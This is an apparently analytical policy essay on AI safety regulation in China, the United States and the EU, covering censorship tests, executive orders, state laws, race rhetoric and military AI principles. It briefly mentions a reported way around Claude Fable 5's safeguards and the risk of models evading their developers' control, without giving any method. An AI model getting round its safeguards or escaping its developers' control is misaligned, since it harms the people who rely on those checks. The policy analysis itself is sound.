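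In these tests, a company asks its model thousands of questions on "sensitive" political and social topics, from inciting people to subvert the state to age discrimination. The model must answer at least 90% of them "correctly". Companies must screen their training data in a similar way. Because a single pass mark covers all the topics, a model can pass even if it does badly on one of them. If 100 of 2,000 questions were about age discrimination, a model could get all 100 wrong and still pass with 95% if it answered the rest correctly.

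The rules strengthened requirements on several of the five counts, since they were compulsory, covered a wide range of public services and gave officials test results to review. Some companies waited several months for permission to release a model, and others gave up on generative AI and turned to industrial uses. The rules' main purpose was to stop chatbots from producing content that Chinese censors forbid, so how much they improved safety depends on which harms one considers.

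Later rules go beyond censorship. Since September 2025, companies have had to label AI-generated content with both a visible mark and hidden information in the file. Sheehan also lists measures against psychological harm to users and job losses. In October 2025, legislators added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law, effective January 2026, as Xinhua reported in *China approves amendment to Cybersecurity Law highlighting safe AI development* (2025). Chambers' *The Evolution and Imperatives of Artificial Intelligence Governance in China* describes that law and the laws on data security and personal information as the foundation for the narrower AI rules.

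China still has no single national AI law. On 3 November 2026, Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, said the government would speed up work on one, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). Wang also promised legislation on data, computing power and algorithms, as well as safety standards for the whole life cycle of an AI system. Such standards might cover everything from choosing training data to retiring old models. The promise changes nothing on any of the five counts until officials publish the texts.

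### Foreign image or domestic control

The order of events supports the argument that China regulated AI for domestic control. Its generative AI rules took effect in mid-2023, and Xi presented his Global AI Governance Initiative that October, so the initiative cannot have caused the rules. Chinese diplomats had circulated papers on AI ethics before then, so foreign image may have played some part. But it seems more likely that China built the system for its own purposes and then found that it could advertise it.

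The coverage of the rules also suggests that reassuring foreign customers was not the government's main aim. The rules apply to services for the public in mainland China and exempt those that a company offers only abroad. A Chinese developer could therefore sell a chatbot in Kenya without putting it through the test that its Chinese version must pass. Kenyan users may not need the test's questions about subversion, but they would also get no benefit from its questions about discrimination.

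Chinese officials mostly give domestic reasons for the planned AI law as well. A deputy justice minister, Wu Zeng, listed it among measures to promote scientific and technological innovation, according to Huanqiu's *我国将加快研究推进人工智能健康发展综合性立法、低空经济立法等*. In July the planning agency's spokesman compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily, according to TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程*. The plan also predates Xi's Shanghai speech of July 2026. By May the cabinet had put faster work on comprehensive AI legislation on its agenda for the year, as MLex reported in *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026), and the justice minister had spoken earlier, at the annual session of parliament, of speeding up research on it.

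China's image abroad is a more plausible influence on what comes next. At the same November press conference, Wang said that AI safety incidents around the world that year had shown that no single company, industry or country could solve the problem. Wang also called for joint safety standards and for countries to warn each other about vulnerabilities, according to Sina Finance's *国家发改委：人工智能安全挑战需要各国共同面对* (2026). A government that wants to help write other countries' rules will find it awkward to lack a comprehensive AI law of its own. Officials from the other 28 founding members of WAICO also have reason to ask what membership requires.

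But China can improve its image without tightening its requirements. *Who Gets to Write the Rules on AI?* (2026), a New York magazine article, draws on interviews with more than a dozen participants in unofficial talks between Chinese and Western experts. By their account, China's reputation as the more responsible power grew faster after Trump took office and discarded federal safeguards. A claim to be safer than a rival can become true because the rival gets worse. In the Cold War case, America had claimed to live up to a principle, and Soviet misconduct could not make that true while schools in Arkansas were segregated.

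The article also calls China's rules inadequate because they deal mainly with harm to consumers, children and businesses, and much less with the large-scale dangers of the most advanced models. Censorship gives the party no reason to check whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or could evade its developers' control. If the new law requires such checks, domestic information control will no longer be enough to explain China's rules. Concern for reputation would explain the change, but officials' own fear of more capable models would explain it equally well. On present evidence, domestic control explains most of the 2023 rules, and concern for China's image abroad has probably affected how China presents them more than what they contain.

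### State laws and federal bills in the United States

In the United States, the states have moved first. California, Illinois and New York have passed laws that make leading developers disclose how they test for "catastrophic risks". California's law, SB 53, defines such a risk as that of a single incident killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047.

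When supporters of these laws talk about leadership, they usually don't mean leading China. When Newsom signed SB 53, its sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, spoke of guardrails to reduce risk and called California a global leader in both innovation and safety. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law that December and said the state was building on California's framework while the federal government lagged behind and failed to protect the public. The competition in these statements is between the states and the federal government. It resembles entrapment in one respect, since each new state law makes federal inaction look worse, but both the audience and the harm are domestic.

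National politicians mention China more often, though not always as a reason for safety rules. In 2023 Senator Chuck Schumer, then planning AI legislation, said that he did not want China to pull ahead, "but at the same time" there had to be "safety and protection" (Navigating AI Risks, *Regulate or Compete?*, 2023). With that "but", Schumer treated competition with China as a limit on regulation that safety had to overcome, whereas a politician held to a claim of American responsibility would have treated safety as part of competing.

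Three major federal AI proposals were before Congress in early December 2026, and none had become law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026): Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft with one Republican supporter. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and would let states keep stricter laws of their own.

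The proposals would strengthen different requirements. Trahan's bill would add government evaluations but no binding federal safety standards. Schiff's would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI draft would go furthest on independent checking and penalties. It would place government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. It would also let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow, although most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

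These provisions suggest that lawmakers were mainly concerned with domestic harm. Liability to third parties compensates victims, and a lawmaker trying mainly to stay ahead of China would be unlikely to let a regulator slow American developers down. This is an inference from the design of the bills, and a sponsor could still present any of them to voters as proof of American leadership. The evidence is stronger in Dudziak's case, where the government stated in a brief that it was acting because of foreign opinion, and no American AI requirement yet has an equivalent statement behind it.

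Sponsors may also have a practical reason to avoid foreign comparisons. In April 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders appeared on an AI safety panel with Chinese researchers. Bessent attacked him on X for inviting foreigners to "tell the United States how to regulate AI". The charge is much milder than those civil rights activists faced in the 1950s, but it similarly makes a domestic demand sound like a rival's. The NAACP answered such charges by showing that its victories helped America abroad. Supporters of AI rules could make the same case to a hostile committee if foreign buyers asked for independently tested models, because they could cite those requests as evidence.

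### Whether heavy regulation made China fall behind

Entrapment can work only if a government thinks it can close the gap without doing itself too much harm. Many American opponents of AI rules say the United States cannot, because regulation would give China the lead. Some of them have assumed that China does not regulate. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, told an interviewer, "Trust me, China is not busy stopping things because of regulation."

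Sheehan replies that China largely caught up with the United States over four years while it had the world's most extensive and burdensome AI regulations. When the generative AI rules took effect in 2023, the best Chinese models were far behind and the gap seemed likely to grow. By early 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek had produced models good enough to cause American technology shares to lose hundreds of billions of dollars in value. Sheehan points out that Chinese companies made this progress under demands far heavier than the voluntary testing in Trump's June 2026 order.

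He does not think regulation caused the success. In his view, money, talented researchers and computing power matter much more than policy, and China trains more top AI researchers than any other country. He gives some credit to how China regulates. China issued narrow rules quickly, revised them often and left many details to technical standards that companies helped to write. Years of meetings with developers also taught officials how the technology works, which made enforcement more reasonable.

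Sheehan's argument is effective against the strongest version of the opposing view, that any serious regulation dooms a country to fall behind, because China has regulated seriously and has not fallen behind. It also improves on an earlier defence of regulation. *Regulate or Compete?* argued in 2023 that America's lead was large enough to allow for safety rules. The shrinking lead has since weakened that argument and strengthened Sheehan's.

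China's progress in catching up cannot show that its rules did little to slow it, because nobody knows how China would have done without them. Suppose Chinese models were 18 months behind in 2023 and 6 months behind two years later. Without the regulatory delays, the gap might have fallen to 3 months, so regulation would account for half of the remaining gap. Comparing the best surviving models also leaves out the companies that abandoned generative AI because of the rules. American controls on chip exports were holding China back during these years too, which makes the effect of its own rules even harder to isolate.

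The Chinese rules also differ from those American lawmakers are considering. Training a chatbot to avoid forbidden political subjects may do little to reduce its other abilities, whereas a limit on how fast capabilities grow would restrict what the two countries are competing on. Sheehan's comparison therefore supports registration, labelling and testing before release more than it supports the most ambitious parts of the SAFE AI draft. He expected American companies' greater access to capital and computing power to help them whatever the rules. Since he wrote, a lead based on that access has left room for at least some of these requirements.

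## How rivalry with China is used to weaken requirements

Some people in Washington still doubt that a country can regulate AI and keep up, despite China's record. American companies and politicians continue to make the race argument, that the government should drop or weaken a safety rule because the rule would let a rival country get ahead. Mark Zuckerberg made this argument as early as 2018, after a scandal over the misuse of Facebook users' data. He told the Senate that if America restricted technologies such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

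Rivalry can also weaken requirements even when no one argues that a rule is too burdensome. A company may offer its nationality as proof that its models are safe, which makes outside testing look unnecessary. Officials may redefine safety as national security, or as staying ahead of China, and stop checking for harms that the new definition leaves out. These shifts attract less notice than a cancelled rule because nobody has to oppose a rule openly.

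### The executive order of June 2026

Before May 2026, some Trump administration officials publicly compared their planned oversight of the most powerful models to an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves medicines before companies can sell them. By May they had retreated to a much weaker draft order that ruled out mandatory licensing. It only invited developers to give the government access to a powerful model up to 90 days before sharing it with other "trusted partners" (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). The developer and the government would choose these partners together, and the partners would use the model to find and fix weaknesses in critical infrastructure.

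Trump planned to sign the order in the Oval Office on 21 May, with AI executives present. He called off the ceremony a few hours beforehand. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he told reporters, adding that he did not want to do anything to get in the way of that lead (Associated Press' *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI* (2026)).

Trump gave competition with China as his reason for not signing the AI executive order, but he may have chosen it as the most respectable of several reasons. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had lobbied against the order overnight, and Sacks reportedly dismissed it as "just something doomers wanted", using a mocking name for people who fear an AI catastrophe. Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) cites some people who described the plans as saying that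 several chief executives could not attend the ceremony. Still, Trump's stated reason is about as direct as evidence of the race argument's influence gets, since the order needed his signature.

He signed a revised order privately on 2 June, twelve days later. The final text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, cuts the period of government access from up to 90 days to up to 30. The period still ends when the developer shares the model with trusted partners, so the public release may come later. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, found only one other notable change, which added the commerce secretary to the chain of consultation. Some people in the industry had wanted the access period limited to 14 days. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR and a former counsel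 to Vance, concluded that Sacks had won a delay but "lost the war", because Trump signed practically the same document.

The shorter period could matter more than Cooksey suggests. Suppose government testers need ten days to set up and ten more for each round of attempts to misuse the model. They could run eight rounds in 90 days but only two in 30, so cutting the time by two thirds would cut the testing by three quarters. But both figures are maximums in a voluntary scheme, so a developer could have offered five days under either version.

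### What the order added

The order compares better with what existed before it than with the draft. Since 2024, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that tests AI models, had been evaluating models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release. On 5 May 2026 it announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*. These arrangements were also voluntary.

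| Count | Change from the testing that existed in May 2026 | Change from the cancelled draft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scope | Gain: a defined class of models, chosen for hacking ability only | None |
| Strictness | Small gain: a standard period of up to 30 days, but no test to pass | Loss: up to 30 days instead of 90 |
| Binding force | None for developers | None |
| Independent checking | Gain: a government benchmark, and a role for the National Security Agency | Loss: less time for testers |
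| Penalties | None | None |

The draft never took effect, so the race argument weakened planned requirements for developers but did not remove any existing ones. In the order, Trump also told the federal cybersecurity agency to issue compulsory directives for protecting civilian agencies' systems within 30 days.

The law, rather than the race argument, may explain why two rows show no change. A writer at Just Security, a legal website, points out that the administration could not lawfully have created a mandatory licence without citing an existing statute or getting a new one from Congress. That limit would have applied even to a president with no interest in China.

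Critics disagreed about whether the order was really voluntary. Senator Sanders said it did "almost nothing to protect Americans", while Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called its voluntarism a "continuing fiction". Wang Daning (2026), in *美发布新版人工智能行政令*, an article on China's military news site, similarly thought that once officials had a standard for certifying the most powerful models, companies would come under pressure to show they met it, and a soft constraint could become a firmer one.

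In mid-June the US government barred foreigners from using Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026) called the ban "chaotic." Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* attributes the decision to an apparent report from Amazon about a way around the model's safeguards, and notes that officials relied on export-control law and had no agreed threshold for danger. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under government pressure, it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of approved organizations. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the result as an involuntary licensing system.

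These actions had real force, but they were poor requirements because Anthropic learned the limit only after it had released the model. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) applied the race argument to the restrictions, warning that they could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals win foreign sales. That complaint is stronger against a sudden ban than against a test with a published pass mark, because a foreign customer who might lose a model overnight has a reason to choose one that nobody can withdraw.

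Officials finished the detailed testing framework in early August, and the large developers agreed to it. Fortune (2026) reported that the administration decided not to publish it. The threshold for which models it covers is classified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed basic unknowns, including who had access to it. Secrecy makes some sense for the tests themselves, because a published hacking test is easy to train for, but less for the rules on who takes part and for how long.

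In September, after Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in AI development, Trump again argued that the country had to keep its lead over China (CNA's *Trump blasts 'sick conspiracy' against AI as warnings mount* (2026)). Two weeks later he and the leaders of six large technology companies signed an accord. The companies promised internal controls, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to read the auditors' reports, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding". An honest outside audit would increase independent checking, but the accord sets no penalty for a company that ignores the auditor's findings.

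### California's SB 1047

The race argument had already faced a major test in California with SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write safety plans, build in a way to shut a model down and hire outside auditors, and it would have allowed the state's attorney general to sue them.

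The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website, stopsb1047.com, that urged Californians to contact their representatives and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The firm's co-founder Marc Andreessen had written that the greatest risk of AI is that China achieves global dominance and the West does not.

Newsom gave different reasons for vetoing SB 1047. He objected that the bill judged models by their size and cost, so it could miss a small model used for something dangerous while burdening a large one used for something trivial. The argument about China may have persuaded him, but his veto message contains no sign of that. The bill's opponents also included people who worried about university research and open-weight models. Opponents did use the race argument against the bill, but it is hard to show that this argument caused the bill's defeat.

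SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed a year after vetoing SB 1047, kept the duty to publish a safety plan but dropped the compulsory outside audits. It is weaker than the vetoed bill on independent checking but still an improvement on having no such law, and it passed despite the same warnings about China.

### OpenAI's 2025 submission and the attempts to override state laws

In March 2025, OpenAI submitted comments on the Trump administration's planned AI Action Plan. It asked for more data centres, faster government adoption of AI and freedom to train models on copyrighted material. It also asked the federal government to override state AI laws and offer companies a voluntary partnership instead, partly to deny China the benefit it might gain from burdensome state rules. Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in the submission and found that OpenAI invoked it in every policy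 proposal.

Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, told Transformer: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Rivalry with China is a better reason for some of the requests than for others. More electricity for data centres would plainly help American companies train larger models. Chinese competition has much less to do with an American novelist's copyright, although OpenAI argued that Chinese developers would use the same books anyway.

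In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of a large budget bill. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), supporters warned that America would lose the AI race to China without it. The bill would have suspended many state requirements without setting federal safety rules to replace them. Despite this warning, the Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1.

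In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that said the United States was in "a race with adversaries for supremacy" and told the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order weakened requirements only to the extent that the task force won cases or the order deterred legislators. New York's governor signed her state's AI safety law that same month. A later bill, the Great American AI Act, would have suspended conflicting state laws for three years in return for light federal rules, but it stalled in the House, according to the blog of Enterprise DNA, an AI training company.

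Opponents of state laws also have a good argument that does not involve China. A company that sells the same model in every state may have to file different reports in each, and Enterprise DNA counted 14 separate state frameworks in 2026. One federal law could remove that duplication and still be as strict as California's. Doug Kelly, chief executive of the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, combines this argument with the one about China, saying a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and let China "surge ahead". But if the objection is to any rule that slows companies down, a strict federal law may be worse than the patchwork, because nobody could avoid it by moving to another state.

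The industry has continued to fund this argument. In August 2025, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz started Leading the Future, a political fund that raised over $100 million. It opposes policies that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority", which a candidate could say of almost any safety rule.

### Nationality in place of evidence

OpenAI's submission also contrasted "American-led AI built on democratic principles" with "CCP-built autocratic, authoritarian AI", referring to the Chinese Communist Party. This distinguishes models by country of origin, where a buyer might expect test results. The contrast can have the same effect as an argument that a safety rule costs too much if officials conclude that American models need less checking.

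A model's country of origin may well help predict whether it is secure. Suppose 30% of Chinese models and 10% of American ones have a serious security flaw. A government department that buys only American models then faces two thirds less risk than if it bought only Chinese ones. But if it buys 20 American models without testing them, it should still expect two to be flawed. A test that catches four in five flawed models would reduce that to 0.4 on average, and the department loses this protection if it treats country of origin as a substitute for testing.

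The same reasoning can be used to discredit people who propose rules. After Sanders's April 2026 panel with Chinese researchers, Kelly said that Chinese propagandists were trying to persuade Americans to stop building data centres and that lawmakers like Sanders were "walking right into it" by calling for more regulation. Whether a rule would work does not depend on whether Beijing would welcome it. A Chinese official might welcome an American law that slows American companies, but might also welcome one that prevents an AI-assisted pandemic.

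The government's action against Fable 5 shows that it has not consistently treated American models as safe. Officials banned foreigners from using the model, which export-control law allowed them to do quickly. But the ban was a poor match for the danger, because if the reported method for getting round the safeguards worked, an American criminal could have used it as easily as a foreign one.

### From AI safety to national security

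CAISI used to be the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up in 2023. In March 2025, Wired reported that the institute's parent agency had told outside research partners to drop references to "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from their work and to prioritise reducing "ideological bias". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the new name that June. He gave the centre a mandate focused largely on national security, while complaining that officials had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security".

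Under that mandate CAISI tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It also evaluates foreign AI systems and works to protect American companies from foreign regulation that Lutnick considered burdensome. The last task is unusual for a testing body, and it could give CAISI some reason to play down faults in American systems that might justify such regulation.

Of the five counts, scope shows the clearest loss, because the purpose no longer covers discrimination and other everyday harms. Binding force and penalties did not change, since neither institute could compel or fine a developer. Independent checking arguably improved, as CAISI had agreements with five large developers by May 2026, compared with two in 2024. The loss in scope counts as weakening rather than hollowing out, because officials dropped the word "safety" openly.

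The June 2026 order narrows the focus further, because the National Security Agency decides whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model" based on its "advanced cyber capabilities". A model that is poor at hacking but very good at helping someone grow a dangerous virus would fall outside the definition, although CAISI might still examine it under a separate agreement. National security is a reasonable place to start when staff are limited. But when an official says that the government tests the most powerful models for safety, listeners may wrongly assume that the tests cover every risk they worry about.

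Some officials equate safety with American leadership. In his attack on Sanders, Bessent wrote that "the real threat to AI safety" was letting any other nation set the global standard. By that definition, a disaster caused by an American model would not count as a safety failure if other countries had adopted American standards.

Something similar happened to privacy. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) cites the legal scholar Ari Waldman's finding that technology executives told one Senate committee in more than fifteen hearings between 2015 and 2020 that privacy means control over what one chooses to disclose. By that definition, a company that offers a settings page can honestly say it cares about privacy while still collecting nearly everything.

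### Delays to the EU's AI Act

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems such as hiring software. The rules were due to start in August 2026. The proposal would delay them until as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI inside products that other safety laws already cover, but would leave most of the duties unchanged.

The Commission's main reason was that companies were supposed to show compliance by following European technical standards, which the standards bodies had not finished writing. Some member states had also failed to name the authorities that would enforce the rules. These problems would have made it hard for companies to comply on time even without competition from China.

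Competition was a second reason, though more with the United States than with China. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness, which shaped the Commission's agenda, described Europe as behind both countries. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause, citing global competition. These companies were most likely to lose customers to American rivals. The US government also encouraged Europe to regulate less. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vance warned that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry and accused authoritarian regimes of using AI for surveillance and propaganda.

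The European Commission sought more time for the AI Act's rules about uses such as hiring, but its powers to enforce the rules for general-purpose models took effect on schedule on 2 August 2026. A government worried about losing a race to build the most powerful models would have postponed the rules on those models first. Although the EU case also involves the general claim that regulation hurts competitiveness, it gives little support to the idea that fear of China drove the delay.

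### Three studies of race rhetoric

*When the Chips Are Down* (2026), by the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, is the broadest study of how technology companies use the race with China. Its account begins in 2017 and draws on newspaper advertisements, company policy papers, congressional testimony and the careers of officials who moved between companies, think tanks and government. One of the co-authors also wrote the Transformer article on Silicon Valley, much of which is based on the paper.

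Rivalry with China has been used to justify opposite policies. Under Biden, a network that included Eric Schmidt, the think tank RAND and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology used it to help bring about strict controls on chip exports. Under Trump, investors and companies closer to the White House used it to argue for fewer rules and more exports. Nvidia called export controls "misguided" and said that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. People tend to cite the rivalry in support of policies they already wanted.

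The article is a history built from chosen examples. It shows many cases in which companies invoked China and some in which they got what they asked for, but it does not count the failures, such as the 99 to 1 vote. It also cannot separate the effect of the argument from the effect of the money behind it. The article discloses a conflict of interest, since Transformer's main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, also funded RAND and the Georgetown centre.

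In the legal article *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, accepts the race argument's aim of national security and asks whether the argument is sound on those terms. The article draws on official documents, company submissions and other scholars' research. Abiri argues that weakening safety rules for speed makes sense only if three assumptions hold: the resulting lead lasts, regulation substantially slows innovation, and going faster makes the country safer on balance.

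He rejects all three. On the first, he cites evidence that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, and argues that a lead of a few months gained by skipping tests would soon disappear. On the second, he argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and can attract investment. On the third, he expects unregulated development to make disinformation, biological weapons and uncontrollable AI more likely for everyone, including the country in the lead.

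The evidence for the second claim is the thinnest because, as Abiri acknowledges, much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules. A limit on factory emissions specifies what to reduce, but AI developers and regulators still disagree about what to measure. The finding on rapid catch-up is also awkward for supporters of national rules, because if Chinese developers can match an American model within months, American safety rules alone cannot keep its dangerous abilities out of the world. Those rules can still govern what American companies release and allow more time to prepare defences.

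Rachel Leach examined six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with about 15 hours of recorded testimony from 21 witnesses. The witnesses came overwhelmingly from the technology industry. Leach looked for recurring themes in how they described the technology and the government's role. Leach found that participants used shared stories about AI's past and future to support particular kinds of regulation, and presented the alternatives as anything from impractical to "anti-American".

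Those hearings matter because senators were still forming their first ideas about the technology. But one Democratic-controlled subcommittee in a single Congress may not be representative, and another reader might classify the same testimony differently. Leach also starts from the view that companies overstate what AI can do, which makes their warnings look self-serving. The study shows which arguments senators heard, but does not show whether those arguments changed any senator's vote.

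### When the race argument is right

The strongest version of the race argument is about safety. A developer with a year's lead can spend three months testing a worrying model and stay ahead, but one with a two-week lead would lose its place, perhaps to a competitor that tests less. If the leader is the more careful party, a rule that uses up its lead could make the world more dangerous. This argument can be made in good faith, and it is close to the reasoning behind Amodei's coalition of democracies.

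How much a rule shortens a lead depends on its design. Suppose American models are six months ahead, and each one must wait 30 days for testing before release. If the developer keeps training the next model in the meantime, the lead in public use falls to five months and stays there, however many models it releases, while the lead inside the laboratory does not change. A 90-day wait would cut the public lead to three months. That is a serious loss, so Trump's objection to the May draft had some basis if companies would in practice have used the whole period. A legal limit on how fast capabilities grow would slow the laboratory itself.

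The argument that rules would endanger America's lead over China is weaker when nobody says how large a lead would be enough. In January 2025 David Sacks said that DeepSeek's success showed how close the race was, and that Trump had therefore been right to revoke Biden's executive order on AI. In May 2026 Trump gave America's lead as his reason not to sign a new order. If a narrow lead and a comfortable lead are both reasons to avoid rules, the argument doesn't depend on the size of the lead. Someone who wanted the lead for the sake of safety would be able to say how large it must be before the US could give up some of it to make AI safer.

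It also matters whether China is trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most mental work as well as people. Transformer points out that China's main plan for spreading AI through the economy never mentions AGI. The country's latest five-year plan only promises to "explore development paths" towards it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, agree that China does not yet appear set on racing to superintelligence, and warn that an American sprint could provoke it to start. They add that at most one country can win such a race, and it may not be the United States. But the heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu AI have all said they want to build AGI, so a close competitor can emerge even if Beijing has no such plan.

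Many objections to AI rules have nothing to do with China. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argues that any regulatory choke point will eventually become a tool of political power. The improvised action against Fable 5 gives some support to that warning, particularly because the administration was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models. But bad rules are a reason to write better ones, with published thresholds and a right of appeal, rather than to go without rules because the country is in a race.

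Not all companies that invoke China want less regulation. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, has promoted fear of Chinese leadership in AI as energetically as anyone, yet in June 2025 he publicly opposed the proposed moratorium on state AI laws, and Anthropic later endorsed California's SB 53. Its rivals suspect that it can bear the cost of compliance more easily than smaller firms, and they may be right, but the rules would still bind Anthropic.

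A better test of the argument is whether a speaker would accept a rule if Chinese developers had to meet an equivalent one. Someone worried only about falling behind should accept it and want the two governments to agree on common tests. Trump has instead rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, even after making progress with Xi at their September summit, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). The US position also affects the debate inside China. The AI Action Plan opens by declaring that the United States is in a race for global dominance. When it came out in July 2025, a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai told Samm Sacks that this line made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.

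## Claims about responsible military AI

In 2026 the US military confirmed that it was using AI in the conflict with Iran and said that humans made the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* (2026). This claim is harder to check than one about a civilian chatbot, which a customer can question, because nobody outside the chain of command could watch officers choose targets in Iran. The officers also had a good reason not to describe the process, since an enemy who knows how long a person spends on each decision can plan around the delay.

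Allies use claims about responsible military AI to judge whether they can lawfully share intelligence with a partner that uses AI and fight alongside its forces. Rivals want to know whether software might start an exchange of fire that no commander ordered. Civilian law is little help with either question, and the EU's AI Act exempts purely military systems, so the claims rest mostly on armed forces' own promises.

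### What the United States and NATO have promised

In February 2020 the US Defense Department adopted five ethical principles under which its AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable" means people can detect unintended behavior and switch off a deployed system. The principles are internal policy, so no foreign government can enforce them.

Few people have been in place to apply the department's responsible AI principles. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, reported in October 2026 that the department's Responsible AI Working Council had no charter and did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Only three of ten authorized responsible AI positions were filled in February 2026, according to a summary that accompanies Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). This comes close to hollowing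 out, because the principles kept their wording while the council meant to apply them did not meet. However, the council never provided an independent check, so outsiders lost less than its name suggests.

Directive 3000.09 has more force because it is an order within the department. The 2023 version requires that autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each attack. It bans no category of weapon, but senior officials must approve many weapons that could select and attack targets on their own, before development and again before use in the field. Some types are exempt, such as supervised defences against incoming missiles, and the deputy secretary can waive the review when there is an urgent military need.

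NATO's six principles of October 2021 closely resemble the American ones, with lawfulness added at the top. NATO later set up a review board to turn them into a certification standard. An allied army would have to meet that standard only if its government wrote it into orders or purchase contracts.

The United States took its claim to responsible military AI to a wider audience in February 2023, when it presented the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in The Hague. By 1 November, 32 states had endorsed it, according to Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023). Three weeks later the number was 47, and an official news story, Vergun's *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (2023), described the American government as "leading global efforts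 to build strong norms". By March 2024 there were 54 endorsing states, which planned three working groups at a meeting the State Department hosted, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024).

The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023) lists ten measures, including senior oversight, rigorous testing and staff training. These are guidelines without legal force, although the summary in AGORA, a policy database, uses the verbs "requires" and "mandates". The text became weaker as it gained supporters. The November version left out the February draft's commitment to human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

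### The weapons that China would ban

China's claim is bolder in form because it includes a prohibition. In a 2021 position paper on military AI, Chinese diplomats called for weapons to remain under human control and urged states not to seek absolute military advantage through AI, a message evidently meant for Washington. In a 2022 working paper for UN talks on autonomous weapons, they divided such weapons into acceptable and unacceptable types and proposed banning the unacceptable ones.

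An unacceptable weapon, by this definition, has five characteristics. It is lethal, it operates without human intervention or control throughout its task, and nobody can stop it once it has started. It kills and injures regardless of conditions, scenarios or targets. It also learns from its surroundings in ways that extend its abilities beyond what people expect.

A weapon seems to fall under the ban only if it meets all five criteria in the definition. A drone that hunts soldiers without any human approval but returns when its operator recalls it would be allowed, because someone can stop it. A military would be unlikely to want a weapon that met all five criteria, since nobody could prevent it from attacking that military's own troops.

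Chinese diplomats can reply that every major power might accept a narrow ban, and that the United States has resisted any new treaty on the subject. They also say that acceptable weapons must always stay under human control. But China's proposed ban would stop very little, and China has not published a review procedure for its own weapons comparable to Directive 3000.09, which the United States offers without any prohibition.

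| Text | Whom it binds | What it demands | Main way out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US ethical principles, 2020 | Defense Department staff | AI that people can trace, test and switch off | No outside enforcement |
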